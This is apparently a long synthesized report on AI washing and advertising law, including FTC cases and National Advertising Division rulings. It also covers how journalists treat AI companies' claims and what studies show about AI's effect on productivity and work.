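A company that says "Our agent will handle 90% of customer calls by 2028" is fairly safe legally if it also warns that the agent still fails on calls about refunds. This protection doesn't cover the claim "Our agent handles 90% of customer calls," because that claim describes the present. It also doesn't apply to SEC cases or initial public offerings.

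Companies get no similar protection for promises to customers. If a phone maker advertises that a feature will arrive in March, the FTC can ask the company what grounds it had for that date.

### Four claims

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that answers emails for small businesses. It could describe the assistant in any of these ways:

| Claim | If customers rely on it | If investors rely on it |
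|---|---|---|
| "98% accurate" | Factual, so the company needs tests on the kinds of emails its customers get | Factual, and possibly fraud if the company knows the true rate is much lower |
| "Works without human help" | Factual, and false if people routinely write or correct the replies | Factual, and likely to be material because staff cost money |
| "The best assistant" | Usually puffery, unless the context suggests a specific comparison | Usually puffery |
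| "Will empower everyone" | Almost always puffery | Almost always puffery, and protected as a forecast if it comes with proper warnings |

A few extra words can change these answers. "The best assistant for insurance questions, according to independent tests" is a factual claim, and the company would need to have those tests to back it up. "Will empower everyone to answer 100 emails an hour" is fairly easy to check.

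A court would have great trouble judging a promise that AI will empower people if the company doesn't say what it means by empowerment or when it will happen. People disagree about what empowerment is, and if some customers feel no more powerful after five years, the company can reply that they need to wait longer. It would also be hard for anyone to show how much money they had lost. A company can therefore be in more legal danger for exaggerating its product's accuracy by 20 percentage points than for promising to transform civilization.

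Mark Zuckerberg's prediction that personal superintelligence will protect freedom is partly a political argument, and most people wouldn't want a judge to decide whether he may make it. But a grand promise can still help sell a product. The FTC's complaint against DoNotPay quoted the company's claim that it would "replace the $200-billion-dollar legal industry with artificial intelligence". The order the FTC won, however, is about whether the service performs like a real lawyer, which can be tested.

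### The FTC's record

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Its chair at the time, Lina Khan, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". One case was against DoNotPay. Three were against companies that sold online shops or training in how to run them, and promised that AI would help make the shops profitable. The FTC alleged that one of these companies, Ascend Ecom, had defrauded customers of at least $25 million, and that another, FBA Machine, had cost customers more than $15.9 million. In these three cases, as in the Air AI case, the FTC objected largely to false promises about earnings.

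Growth Cave, a similar business, sold software that would supposedly "automate nearly 100% of the process" of setting up and running an online course. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) quotes the FTC's allegation that users had to upload their advertisements, set appointments and enter the messages to potential customers themselves. The orders against the company's two chief executives, announced in January 2026, ban them from selling business opportunities and from making misleading claims about AI. The FTC also obtained judgments of $48.6 million. The defendants had to sell assets, including a multimillion-dollar house and two luxury cars, but the FTC suspended part of the judgments because they couldn't pay the full amount.

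In the "Active Listening" case, Cox Media Group and two smaller firms told local businesses that their AI could listen to conversations through people's phones and other devices, then show advertisements to those who had mentioned something relevant. The FTC alleged in May 2026 that the service used no voice data and that the companies were buying email lists from data brokers and reselling them at a large markup.

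The companies had also said that people agreed to the listening by accepting the terms of service for their apps. The FTC replied that this wouldn't count as consent to recording inside someone's home, so the product would have been illegal even if it had worked. The three firms agreed to pay $930,000 in total to compensate Cox's customers, and the FTC (2026) made the orders final in August. The orders last 20 years, and the companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*.

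Lawyers disagree about how many such cases there have been. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts "Active Listening" as the thirteenth since 2024. But *FTC Brings Dozen AI-Washing Enforcement Cases* (2026), a press release from the legal directory Global Law Experts, counts at least twelve in 2025 alone. Fleischaker's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026) also counts more than a dozen that year.

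If DLA Piper's thirteen cases include the five from Operation AI Comply and the one from May 2026, at most seven are left for 2025. The other two sources may define AI washing more broadly, but neither lists its cases, so readers can't check. DLA Piper's count seems more reliable because the firm has followed the cases as they came out, and in February 2026 it knew of only three since April 2025. The firm also noticed that seven of the latest eight cases involved claims made to other businesses, so companies can't assume that the FTC protects only individual shoppers.

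### Why the FTC dropped its Rytr order

The fifth case in Operation AI Comply was about what customers might do with an AI product. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce unlimited customer reviews from a few words of instruction. The FTC alleged that the reviews contained invented details, that some users had generated tens of thousands of them, and that Rytr was giving people the means to deceive others. Rytr agreed to stop offering the feature. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted against bringing the case.

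Ferguson later became chairman, and President Trump's AI Action Plan told the FTC to reconsider any orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22, 2025, the FTC voted 2–0 to set aside the Rytr order. The *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gave legal reasons as well as political ones. The original complaint didn't allege that Rytr had written any deceptive marketing, that it knew customers were breaking the law, or even that anyone had published a false review written with its software. The tool also had honest uses, such as drafting a review for the customer to correct. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the complaint's reasoning would also condemn the makers of pencils and printers.

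That is a good objection to the complaint as the FTC wrote it, though an AI tool can produce fake reviews far faster than a person with a pencil. The decision doesn't make it safer to exaggerate what AI can do, because the FTC said it would keep pursuing companies that deceive people about their AI's capabilities. According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, the FTC announced about half an hour later that it had warned ten companies about possible violations of its rule on consumer reviews.

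The FTC also kept a narrower version of the legal theory it had used against Rytr. It accused the two smaller "Active Listening" firms of giving Cox misleading sales material to use on Cox's customers. Under the earlier Rytr decision, that is a proper reason to hold a supplier responsible.

### Apple, Microsoft and private lawsuits

None of these cases involves the biggest technology companies, but the advertising industry's National Advertising Division has challenged some of them. Apple advertised Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, as "available now" before it had released several of them. It also ran a commercial for a version of its assistant, Siri, that could answer questions using a person's calendar, then announced in March 2025 that this version was delayed. In April, the Division recommended that Apple change or drop the "available now" claim. Apple's footnotes said some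 features would come later, but the Division thought they were too easy to miss. Apple disagreed with part of the ruling but said it would comply. Microsoft responded similarly to the Division's ruling on Copilot.

Fleischaker writes that the Division's recurring concerns about AI include companies advertising features before releasing them and relying on users' perceptions as evidence of productivity. The second was the problem with Microsoft's survey. The Division's decisions don't have the force of law, but they are public, and regulators and opposing lawyers can use them. They may also come faster than a court's, which helps when a product changes every few months.

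In 2025, iPhone buyers and Apple shareholders sued separately over the delayed Siri. The buyers said they had paid for features they didn't get. The shareholders claimed Apple had misled them about how soon the features would be ready, which is harder to prove because a company can be wrong about a schedule without lying. One phone is rarely worth a lawsuit, so buyers need to sue as a group. Tesla's customers in California lost the right to do that because they couldn't show that all of them had seen the company's claim.

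German law lets trade associations sue over advertising without finding a buyer who lost money, though banning an advertisement doesn't compensate buyers. In 2020, in a case brought by one such association, the Wettbewerbszentrale, a regional court in Munich barred Tesla from advertising "Autopilot included" and "full potential for autonomous driving". The court found that such phrases would make ordinary buyers think the car could drive without human intervention. The ruling was open to appeal.

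### Is existing law enough?

Ferguson thinks existing law is enough, at least for now. In a statement quoted in Inside Privacy's *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims*, he called it "foolish" to impose comprehensive regulations at the start of a possible technological revolution. He wants the FTC to treat illegal conduct involving AI like any other. The cases give his view considerable support. The FTC easily applied a test from 1983 to an AI text detector without first having to settle what counts as AI. A law specifically for AI claims would need a definition, and sellers could try to word their claims to avoid it.

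The case for changing the law is stronger for penalties. A company that invents an accuracy rate may only have to stop using it, as Workado did, and can keep the money it made from sales in the meantime. According to DLA Piper, if the "Active Listening" companies hadn't settled, the FTC would have had to win an administrative case and then a second one in federal court to get any money for customers. Even a large judgment recovers little if the defendants no longer have the money, and Air AI's owners had to hand over only $50,000. There have also been only thirteen cases in more than two years, although thousands of companies say they sell AI agents. Almost all have ended in settlements, so judges have had few chances to explain which claims are unlawful.

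Britain can punish AI washing without a special law against it. Since April 2025, its Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first. Giving an American regulator the same power would probably deter more false claims than a new definition of AI. It might also lead cautious companies to stop making useful claims that are true but expensive to prove.

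A cheaper reform would be to extend one part of the Workado order to every company that advertises an accuracy rate. Workado must describe the evidence for any claim about how well its detector works on its website within a day of making the claim. Under a broader rule, companies would still choose tests that flattered them, but customers could see whether those tests resembled their own work, and competitors and journalists could do some of the checking.

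In a draft policy, the FTC warned that companies may be deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" their models' answers to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A company could then face a state penalty for leaving its model's answers unchanged and a federal case for changing them. It might avoid the federal case by telling customers what it had changed, since the FTC's test for deception depends on whether people are likely to be misled.

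## How do journalists and commentators treat the companies' claims?

Regulators examine very few of the claims companies make about AI, so most people depend on journalists to find out which are true. Journalists have often taken their topics and quotations from the companies, though leading newspapers have been more critical than complaints about "AI hype" suggest. Commentators disagree about whether the public is in more danger of overestimating or underestimating AI.

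### From the announcement to the article

In December 2019 the New York Times published a 1,500-word feature about Bakpax, an AI product for schools. In *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* (2022), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe 19 problems with the article. The reporter relied almost entirely on company spokespeople, borrowed from the company's publicity, and played down the work teachers had to do, such as preparing and digitizing assignments. Bakpax shut down in May 2022. Startups fail for many reasons, so this doesn't prove the product was bad, but the article hadn't mentioned how often educational technology disappoints.

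An article like this is easy to produce. The company writes a press release, offers an executive for interview, and often briefs selected reporters early on condition that they all publish at the same time. Each reporter then has a nearly finished story, and anyone who takes days to check it will publish after competitors who don't. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the journalism professor Marisa Porto says that the news business rewards whatever is new. Charlie Warzel, who covers technology for The Atlantic, adds that reporters rush to cover a topic because everyone they follow online is discussing it.

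Reporters also have a reason not to annoy executives, because they need them to keep talking. Executives depend on reporters less than they once did. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a study by the media measurement firm CARMA, describes podcasts as a favorite place for chief executives to speak positively about AI.

Independent experts get less space than industry insiders. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) examined a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. The newspaper tended to call insiders "experts" and to present academics and campaigners as skeptics. One article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Being an outsider helps in judging a sales claim, but before a launch insiders may be the only people who have used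 the product.

Few reporters return to the story. Porto would like them to ask whether the product worked and whether people adopted it, but by the time anyone can answer, "we've often moved on to the next new thing".

### What studies of the coverage have found

In 2018, researchers analyzed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia and six times as many as from government. J. Scott Brennen, who led the study, said that newsrooms had been cutting their science and technology reporting.

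But an article about a product can still be critical of it. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines how an article's tone relates to the people it cites. The study covered 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Three trained coders recorded whether each article made advantages more prominent than costs (benefit framing) and whether the people it cited were invested in the AI product under discussion. University researchers who were developing the product counted as invested.

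| Who the article cited | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The difference is large, but it is a correlation. The subject of an article affects both its tone and its sources. A reporter covering a new voice for Alexa will call Amazon and describe what the voice can do, while one covering biased facial recognition will call the people it has harmed. Framing also varied by newspaper. The Wall Street Journal published almost half of the articles, and 58% of its coverage had benefit framing, compared with 29% at the Washington Post. To isolate the effect of sources, an editor could pick half of the newsroom's product stories at random, require one extra call to an uninvolved expert for each, and compare them with the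 other half.

Reporters can also supply the criticism themselves. Among articles that cited only people with a vested interest, 38% in the New York Times still emphasized drawbacks, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

Vicsek and colleagues found little hype in the 208 articles they studied, with hype defined as very high expectations of a technology, expressed in strong language and spread by rising attention. Most articles used no grandiose language, and those that did usually had only a sentence or two of it, connected with someone from the industry. More articles said that AI had fallen short of earlier promises. But the sample ends five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, during a dip in coverage. Only 5 of the articles mentioned fear of massive job losses, which has since become one of the main subjects of AI news.

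João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied a later period, June 2020 to September 2023, in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. They also rejected the idea that newspapers simply spread hype, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. They found "open-ended technological inevitability", in which AI will certainly change society but nobody knows how. Magalhães thinks that this served the big technology companies, and that reporters should have given more space to people who want to resist AI. He has a point, because a newspaper can criticize every product and still accept the companies' premise that AI is coming whatever anyone wants. However, some of what looked inevitable did happen, and reporters can't treat the arrival of a tool with a billion users as an open question.

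In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, wrote that research mostly shows coverage of AI to be positive. A review of 30 studies found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Nielsen was responding to people who build AI, who often complain that the coverage is relentlessly negative.

Both sides may be right about different countries. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two AI models to label 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They added 4,000 articles that had turned up in the same search but weren't mainly about AI. The articles dated from January 2022 to September 2024. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13–15% elsewhere. But North American coverage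 of AI was still less negative than the region's articles on other subjects, 41% of which were negative.

North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson. The gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for each article's tone. That adjustment may go too far, since an article can be negative because its author is worried about AI. The comparison with other subjects is better evidence that North American news is generally gloomy.

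### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

In *Covering AI in Danish business*, the Danish journalists Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) read all the 2025 coverage of AI in Danish companies that they could find in print and on two broadcasters' websites. They classified the headlines and subheadings of 498 articles and found 47% positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative. Trade publications were more favourable (54% positive, 11% negative) than the national press (38% positive, 34% negative).

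A third of the 498 Danish articles were about companies' strategy and market position, and only about 12% were about finances and operations, where results might appear. Only 27 were about companies that used little or no AI, and most of those were negative. Readers will rarely hear about companies that may have made a sensible decision to drop AI, such as a bakery that tried an AI ordering system and went back to the telephone.

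Coverage had become more negative by 2026. For CARMA, Sanchis evaluated 6,006 articles published from January to June 2026 in 500 leading outlets around the world. Positive coverage fell from 57% in 2025 to 47%, and negative coverage rose from 13% to 28%. The figures warrant some caution because CARMA advises companies on publicity and changed its sample from 37 countries and territories in 2025 to 45 in 2026, according to its report *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026). Still, the added countries are unlikely to explain why the negative share more than doubled.

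Executives remained the main commentators. In Sanchis's chart, chief executives make up 30% of the leading commentators, other senior executives 25%, and academics 14%. The report's summary says that chief executives alone were almost half, which doesn't match the chart. Being quoted didn't always help executives, since about 11% of the coverage of chief executives and AI was about layoffs, and just over half of that was negative.

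### What newsrooms gain from the word "AI"

News organizations report on AI, but they also build tools with it and compete for money to do so, which gives them their own reasons to use the word. *AI Hype in Journalism* (2026), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Digital Journalism*, treats hype as part of newsroom routines as well as exaggerated talk from technology companies.

The special issue's best example is the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency. For *AI Hype and its Function*, Schaetz and Schjøtt spent eight months following the AP's effort, with data scientists from American universities, to develop AI tools for five local newsrooms. *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* (Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin, 2025) explains that people at the AP found it easier to justify the work they wanted to do, and to get resources for it, when they described it as "AI projects".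 Some of these projects were existing automation under a new name, according to *AI hype in journalism*, an online summary of the special issue's introduction.

Renaming an AP project would be a mild form of AI washing if the project contained no AI, but the people involved were also trying to pay for useful tools. In Cho's *Q&A with Nadja Schaetz*, Schaetz explains that a tiny newsroom can't simply experiment, because taking a reporter off other work is expensive. Someone has to describe what the tool might achieve before anyone knows whether it will. The tools also created more work, because people had to check the output at several stages. Managers kept reminding their teams that these were experiments with no guaranteed result.

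This research is about how newsrooms build tools, so it doesn't show that AP reporters went easier on AI companies. Lewis and colleagues describe a more relevant case in China, where journalists who worried about their independence sought approval to report critically on possible AI partners. The word "AI" may also affect which sources reporters use. According to the same online summary, stories about "automation" used to rely on government officials, while stories about "AI" rely on technology executives.

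### Narayanan and Kapoor, Bender and Hanna, and their critics

Narayanan and Kapoor, who also wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), think that some AI works well and some hardly works at all, and that reporters should ask for evidence in each case. One of their examples is a 2019 CNN article with the headline claim that AI might diagnose disease as well as specialists. In the study behind the article, fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices. An expert said at the end of the article that this was the real message.

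Some of their advice is out of date. The first of their 18 pitfalls is describing AI systems as acting without human supervision, or implying that they soon may. That warning was reasonable in 2022, but the best agents can now do hours of skilled work unsupervised, so a reporter who followed it strictly would mislead readers. Their warnings about evidence, such as the one against printing "90% accuracy" without explaining how it was measured, are as useful as ever.

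The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in *The AI Con* (2025). They consider "AI" a marketing term for a jumble of unrelated technologies, and they think language models produce plausible text without understanding it. They recommend ridiculing the companies' claims. They are right that the label hides differences between systems, and often people's work too. But a model can write working code whether or not it understands anything, as the compiler written by Claude agents showed. Bender and Hanna can still object to how much energy the systems use and how workers are treated, even if the systems work well.

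Other commentators think skeptics have missed real progress. In April 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column listed "Six facts. No hyperbole", including that OpenAI and Anthropic say their best coding models "are now building themselves". The fact here is only that the companies say so. Judging by Anthropic's later count of how much of its research Claude leads, the phrase was premature but the trend was real. In September Axios added that lab employees' predictions sound stranger than they are because the labs work with models the public hasn't seen. That access is a good reason to listen to the employees, though outsiders can't check claims about models they can't use.

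The best evidence for this third group may be the newspaper articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied. On June 29, 2022, the Wall Street Journal reported that researchers said it was time to "reset expectations" of AI. ChatGPT came out five months later. The reporters were right about the products that existed then. IBM's Watson, for example, had failed to live up to its promises. But an accurate article about what a product can't do this year may lead readers to think it won't do it next year either.

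### Can critics spread hype?

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, thinks critics often help the companies they attack, a pattern he called "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. A company says its technology is enormously powerful and will make life better. The critic accepts the claim of power without checking whether the technology works, and says it will make life worse. The public then hears the company's main claim repeated by someone with no apparent reason to exaggerate.

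The writer Cory Doctorow has applied Vinsel's idea of criti-hype to Meta's advertising business. Meta wants investors to believe that it is amazingly good at making people buy things, as Belshaw explains in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. A critic who warns that Facebook controls people's minds is repeating that sales pitch. Vice has used Vinsel's argument against predictions that AI will destroy humanity.

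According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel also complained in 2024 that scholars who say they care about harm keep studying fashionable technologies that hardly anyone uses yet, when they could study things that are hurting people now.

A claim can suit a company and still be true, however. A translator who fears that AI will take most of her work agrees with the companies that sell translation software, and she may be right. Waiting until a technology is common before studying it also has a drawback, because by then companies have built it into their products and governments find it harder to change. Vinsel's argument is most convincing against critics whose only evidence is the company's word. Even a frightened translator isn't spreading hype if she can show that three of her clients have switched to software and what they now pay.

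### Are the companies' own warnings advertising?

AI companies also warn about their own products. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic unveiled a model it considered too powerful for general release, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated his concern about a serious employment crisis. Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing", as Axios reports in *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). Altman is a competitor and had himself signed a public statement in 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI.

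People without a rival product to sell have made the same complaint. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport calls the practice "doom trolling" and compares it to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), sees a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental damage and exploited workers.

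Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks the warnings also protect companies from regulation. Tobacco companies used to ask for more research into harms that scientists had already found. AI companies, he argues, talk about future catastrophes so that politicians will worry less about discrimination and deepfakes, and will trust the companies to handle the danger. He points out that in March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in developing new language models, but that none of them paused.

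The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't show that the warnings were part of a plan. The Future of Life Institute organized the call for a pause, and many signatories were academics. The European Union later passed its AI Act in 2024, with rules against discrimination and additional duties for companies whose models might pose systemic risks. If the executives were trying to avoid regulation by talking about catastrophe, the attempt partly backfired.

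Some of the people giving these warnings had little to gain. Fortune (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and that he put the chance of a catastrophe at 10–20%. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Their resignations are good evidence that they were sincere, though they could still be mistaken, and companies could still find such fears useful for marketing.

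Warnings may not be good advertising. In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) writes that by the 1930s airlines were keeping mountains, night flights and maintenance out of their advertisements because these made people think of crashes. She thinks Amodei's constant talk of safety makes the whole AI industry seem dangerous. Amodei replies that people distrust AI because the industry hasn't yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised. Neither has tested their explanation. Gioino also notes that Anthropic's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate customers, so the effect of a warning could depend on who hears it.

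For a long time, the warnings brought Anthropic little attention. According to CARMA, it received 4% of the coverage of AI companies in 2025, compared with OpenAI's 22%. Its share rose to 17% in the first half of 2026. Sanchis attributes the rise mainly to the company's disputes with the US government.

Reporters can't know executives' motives, but they can find out what a warning costs the company. OpenAI gave up sales when it shelved a model over safety concerns. Limiting a model to a few partners also costs sales, though it may make the model more desirable. If a warning doesn't change what the company builds or releases, it costs nothing, and reporters can reasonably treat it like any other promotional statement until the company offers evidence.

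### Checks a reporter can apply

Suppose a company announces that its AI agent handles 80% of a city's calls about garbage collection without human help. A reporter could check the claim like this:

1. **Ask what "handles" means.** A caller who gives up and hangs up shouldn't count as a success.
2. **Ask where the 80% comes from.** The company may have counted only simple calls, or only one good week.
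3. **Find the people.** Contractors may be correcting the agent's work, and city employees may be calling residents back.
4. **Compare it with what came before.** If a recorded message used to answer 60% of callers' questions, the agent has added much less than 80% suggests.
5. **Talk to someone the company didn't suggest.** A call center worker would be a good choice. So would an academic, as long as the reporter asks who pays for their research.
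6. **Try the current version.** This protects against dismissing a product because of how it performed two years ago, as well as against believing a demonstration.
7. **Set a date to go back.** Six months later, the city will know whether it has renewed the contract.

Companies' warnings need the same scrutiny as their promises. If a company says its next agent could shut down a city's phone system, a reporter can ask which outsiders have seen the evidence and what the company will now do differently.

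A reporter on an afternoon deadline can't do all of this, but can still ask how the company counted the calls and, if it won't answer, report the refusal alongside the 80% figure.

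## Does AI save people time and improve their work?

AI makes many tasks faster, and programmers who use it now produce much more code. Few people seem to work shorter hours, because most fill the time they save with other work. Researchers have found little effect so far on average pay, but employment of young people has fallen in the occupations where AI is most useful.

### A survey of journalists

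Supporters of AI in newsrooms have long promised that it would take over low-level tasks and leave journalists more time for interviews and investigations. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* surveyed 1,004 British journalists between August and November 2024. More than half used AI at least once a week, most commonly for transcription, translation and checking grammar. Frequent users were more likely than others to say they did low-level tasks too often. They were also no more satisfied with the time they had for complex and creative work, and journalists who never used AI were the most satisfied.

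This is a bad sign for the promise, but a survey taken at one point in time can't show what AI changed. Suppose a court reporter used to spend 15 hours a week typing up recordings, while a columnist spent one. The reporter has more reason to try AI transcription. Even if it cuts her typing to eight hours, she will probably still report more drudgery than the columnist. The survey would then link AI use with drudgery, even though AI had cut her typing by nearly half.

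AI may also have created dull tasks, such as cleaning data, writing prompts and checking output. The researchers suggest both explanations and say that their data can't settle the matter. A better study would survey the same journalists before and after they started using AI, ideally giving a random half of them the tools first. But the survey does show that in late 2024 frequent AI users still felt they had too much dull work.

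### From a faster task to a shorter week

People who say AI "saves time" may mean that a task takes less time, that a worker produces more in a week, or that the worker goes home earlier. They may also hope that the job will pay better or become more pleasant. A task can take less time without any of these other changes.

An office worker with a 40-hour week might spend eight hours of it writing reports. An AI tool that cut her writing time by 30% would save her 2.4 hours, or 6% of her week. If she then needed an hour to check the reports for invented figures, she would save only 1.4 hours, or 3.5%. The seller could honestly advertise the 30% if it said that the figure didn't include checking.

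Surveys have found similar savings. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reported that chatbot users in Denmark saved an average of 3% of their working time. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) put the saving at 3.8% in South Korea. Both figures are based on workers' own estimates, which can be badly wrong.

### Programmers and the 2025 slowdown

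METR's trial from early 2025 is the best-known example of such a mistake. Sixteen experienced programmers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers believed it had made them faster. On average, their estimates of the time AI saved them were about 40 percentage points too high.

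That result comes from tools that programmers have since replaced. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the trial missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave programmers less reason to accept working without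 AI.

The refusals are also evidence about job quality, because people may prefer working with a tool even if they are wrong about how much time it saves. One programmer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

### Twice as many code changes

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of code changes each engineer completed. Proposed changes per active developer rose from about 21 a month to 44.

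AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI with coworkers' output in the same months, and found a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase reached everybody at once in early 2026, and could be due to better AI models or to something else the company did. The true effect is therefore between 1.5 and 2.09 times.

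A public target also gives people a reason to cheat, for example by splitting one change into three. The developers don't seem to have done this, because the typical change grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one did not rise, which suggests that quality didn't fall sharply.

But people checked less of the work. The number of changes per reviewer doubled, the share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote any comments fell from 39% to 21%. AI systems did much of the reviewing instead. A change with a serious flaw doesn't get reversed if nobody notices the flaw, so the steady reversal rate is weaker evidence of quality than it would be if people had kept reviewing as carefully as before.

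The company was also close to an ideal customer for AI. It put no limit on spending, and by April 2026 the average developer was using $856 worth of one tool a month. When developers adopted AI, their output rose 44% in newer codebases but only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. A bank with 30-year-old software shouldn't expect its programmers to double their output because this company's did.

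### More code, fewer extra products

More code is useful only if it becomes software that people want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. This is what they estimate for developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

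| What the developer produced | Amount compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Changes proposed for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

A company could truthfully advertise 17 times as much code, or 180% more coding activity (the 2.8 in the table), for a tool that led to 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found that new apps had become more common overall across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, had not increased in any of them.

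They attribute the shrinking gains to bottlenecks. Suppose writing code takes a third of the time needed for a release, and planning, reviewing and testing take the rest. If AI wrote the code instantly, each release would still take two-thirds as long, so the team could produce at most 50% more releases. To exceed that, it would have to speed up the other stages too. Agents that test and review code may eventually do this, since the best ones can already finish hours of work unaided.

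The figures leave out software that companies build for their own use, which could be improving even though it never appears in an app store. Customers may also need time to discover new apps, and a program with only a few users can still be worth writing if they need it.

The gap between code and useful output is harder to measure inside AI companies. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a personal note, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that this implied more than twice as much output per researcher, if the new code was as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

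In another survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small project. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong earlier participants had been, reported the smallest gains in value.

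### Beginners and experts

The strongest trial evidence that AI helps beginners most comes from three field experiments by Kevin Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues. Microsoft, Accenture and a third company randomly chose which of nearly 5,000 programmers got an AI autocomplete tool. Those with access completed about 26% more tasks, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 6% to 46%. Less experienced programmers used the tool more and gained more from it.

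Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found the same pattern among 5,172 customer support workers, whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during chats, and workers with access to it resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled workers gained little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Customers also became more polite and asked to speak to a manager less often.

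By contrast, Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes an analysis of 30 million contributions by about 160,000 programmers, which found that beginners used AI most but experienced programmers got the productivity gains. A study by He and colleagues found similar gains at most levels of seniority.

The difference may depend on whether the worker can spot a bad answer. The support assistant was trained on past conversations, so it could offer a new worker replies that had already worked for someone else. A beginner who asks for code may accept a plausible answer that fails a month later, while an experienced programmer would have rejected it. If so, AI should help a company's new staff most where the problems are familiar and mistakes show up quickly. Beginners who rely on AI may also learn less, which these productivity figures would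 not measure.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

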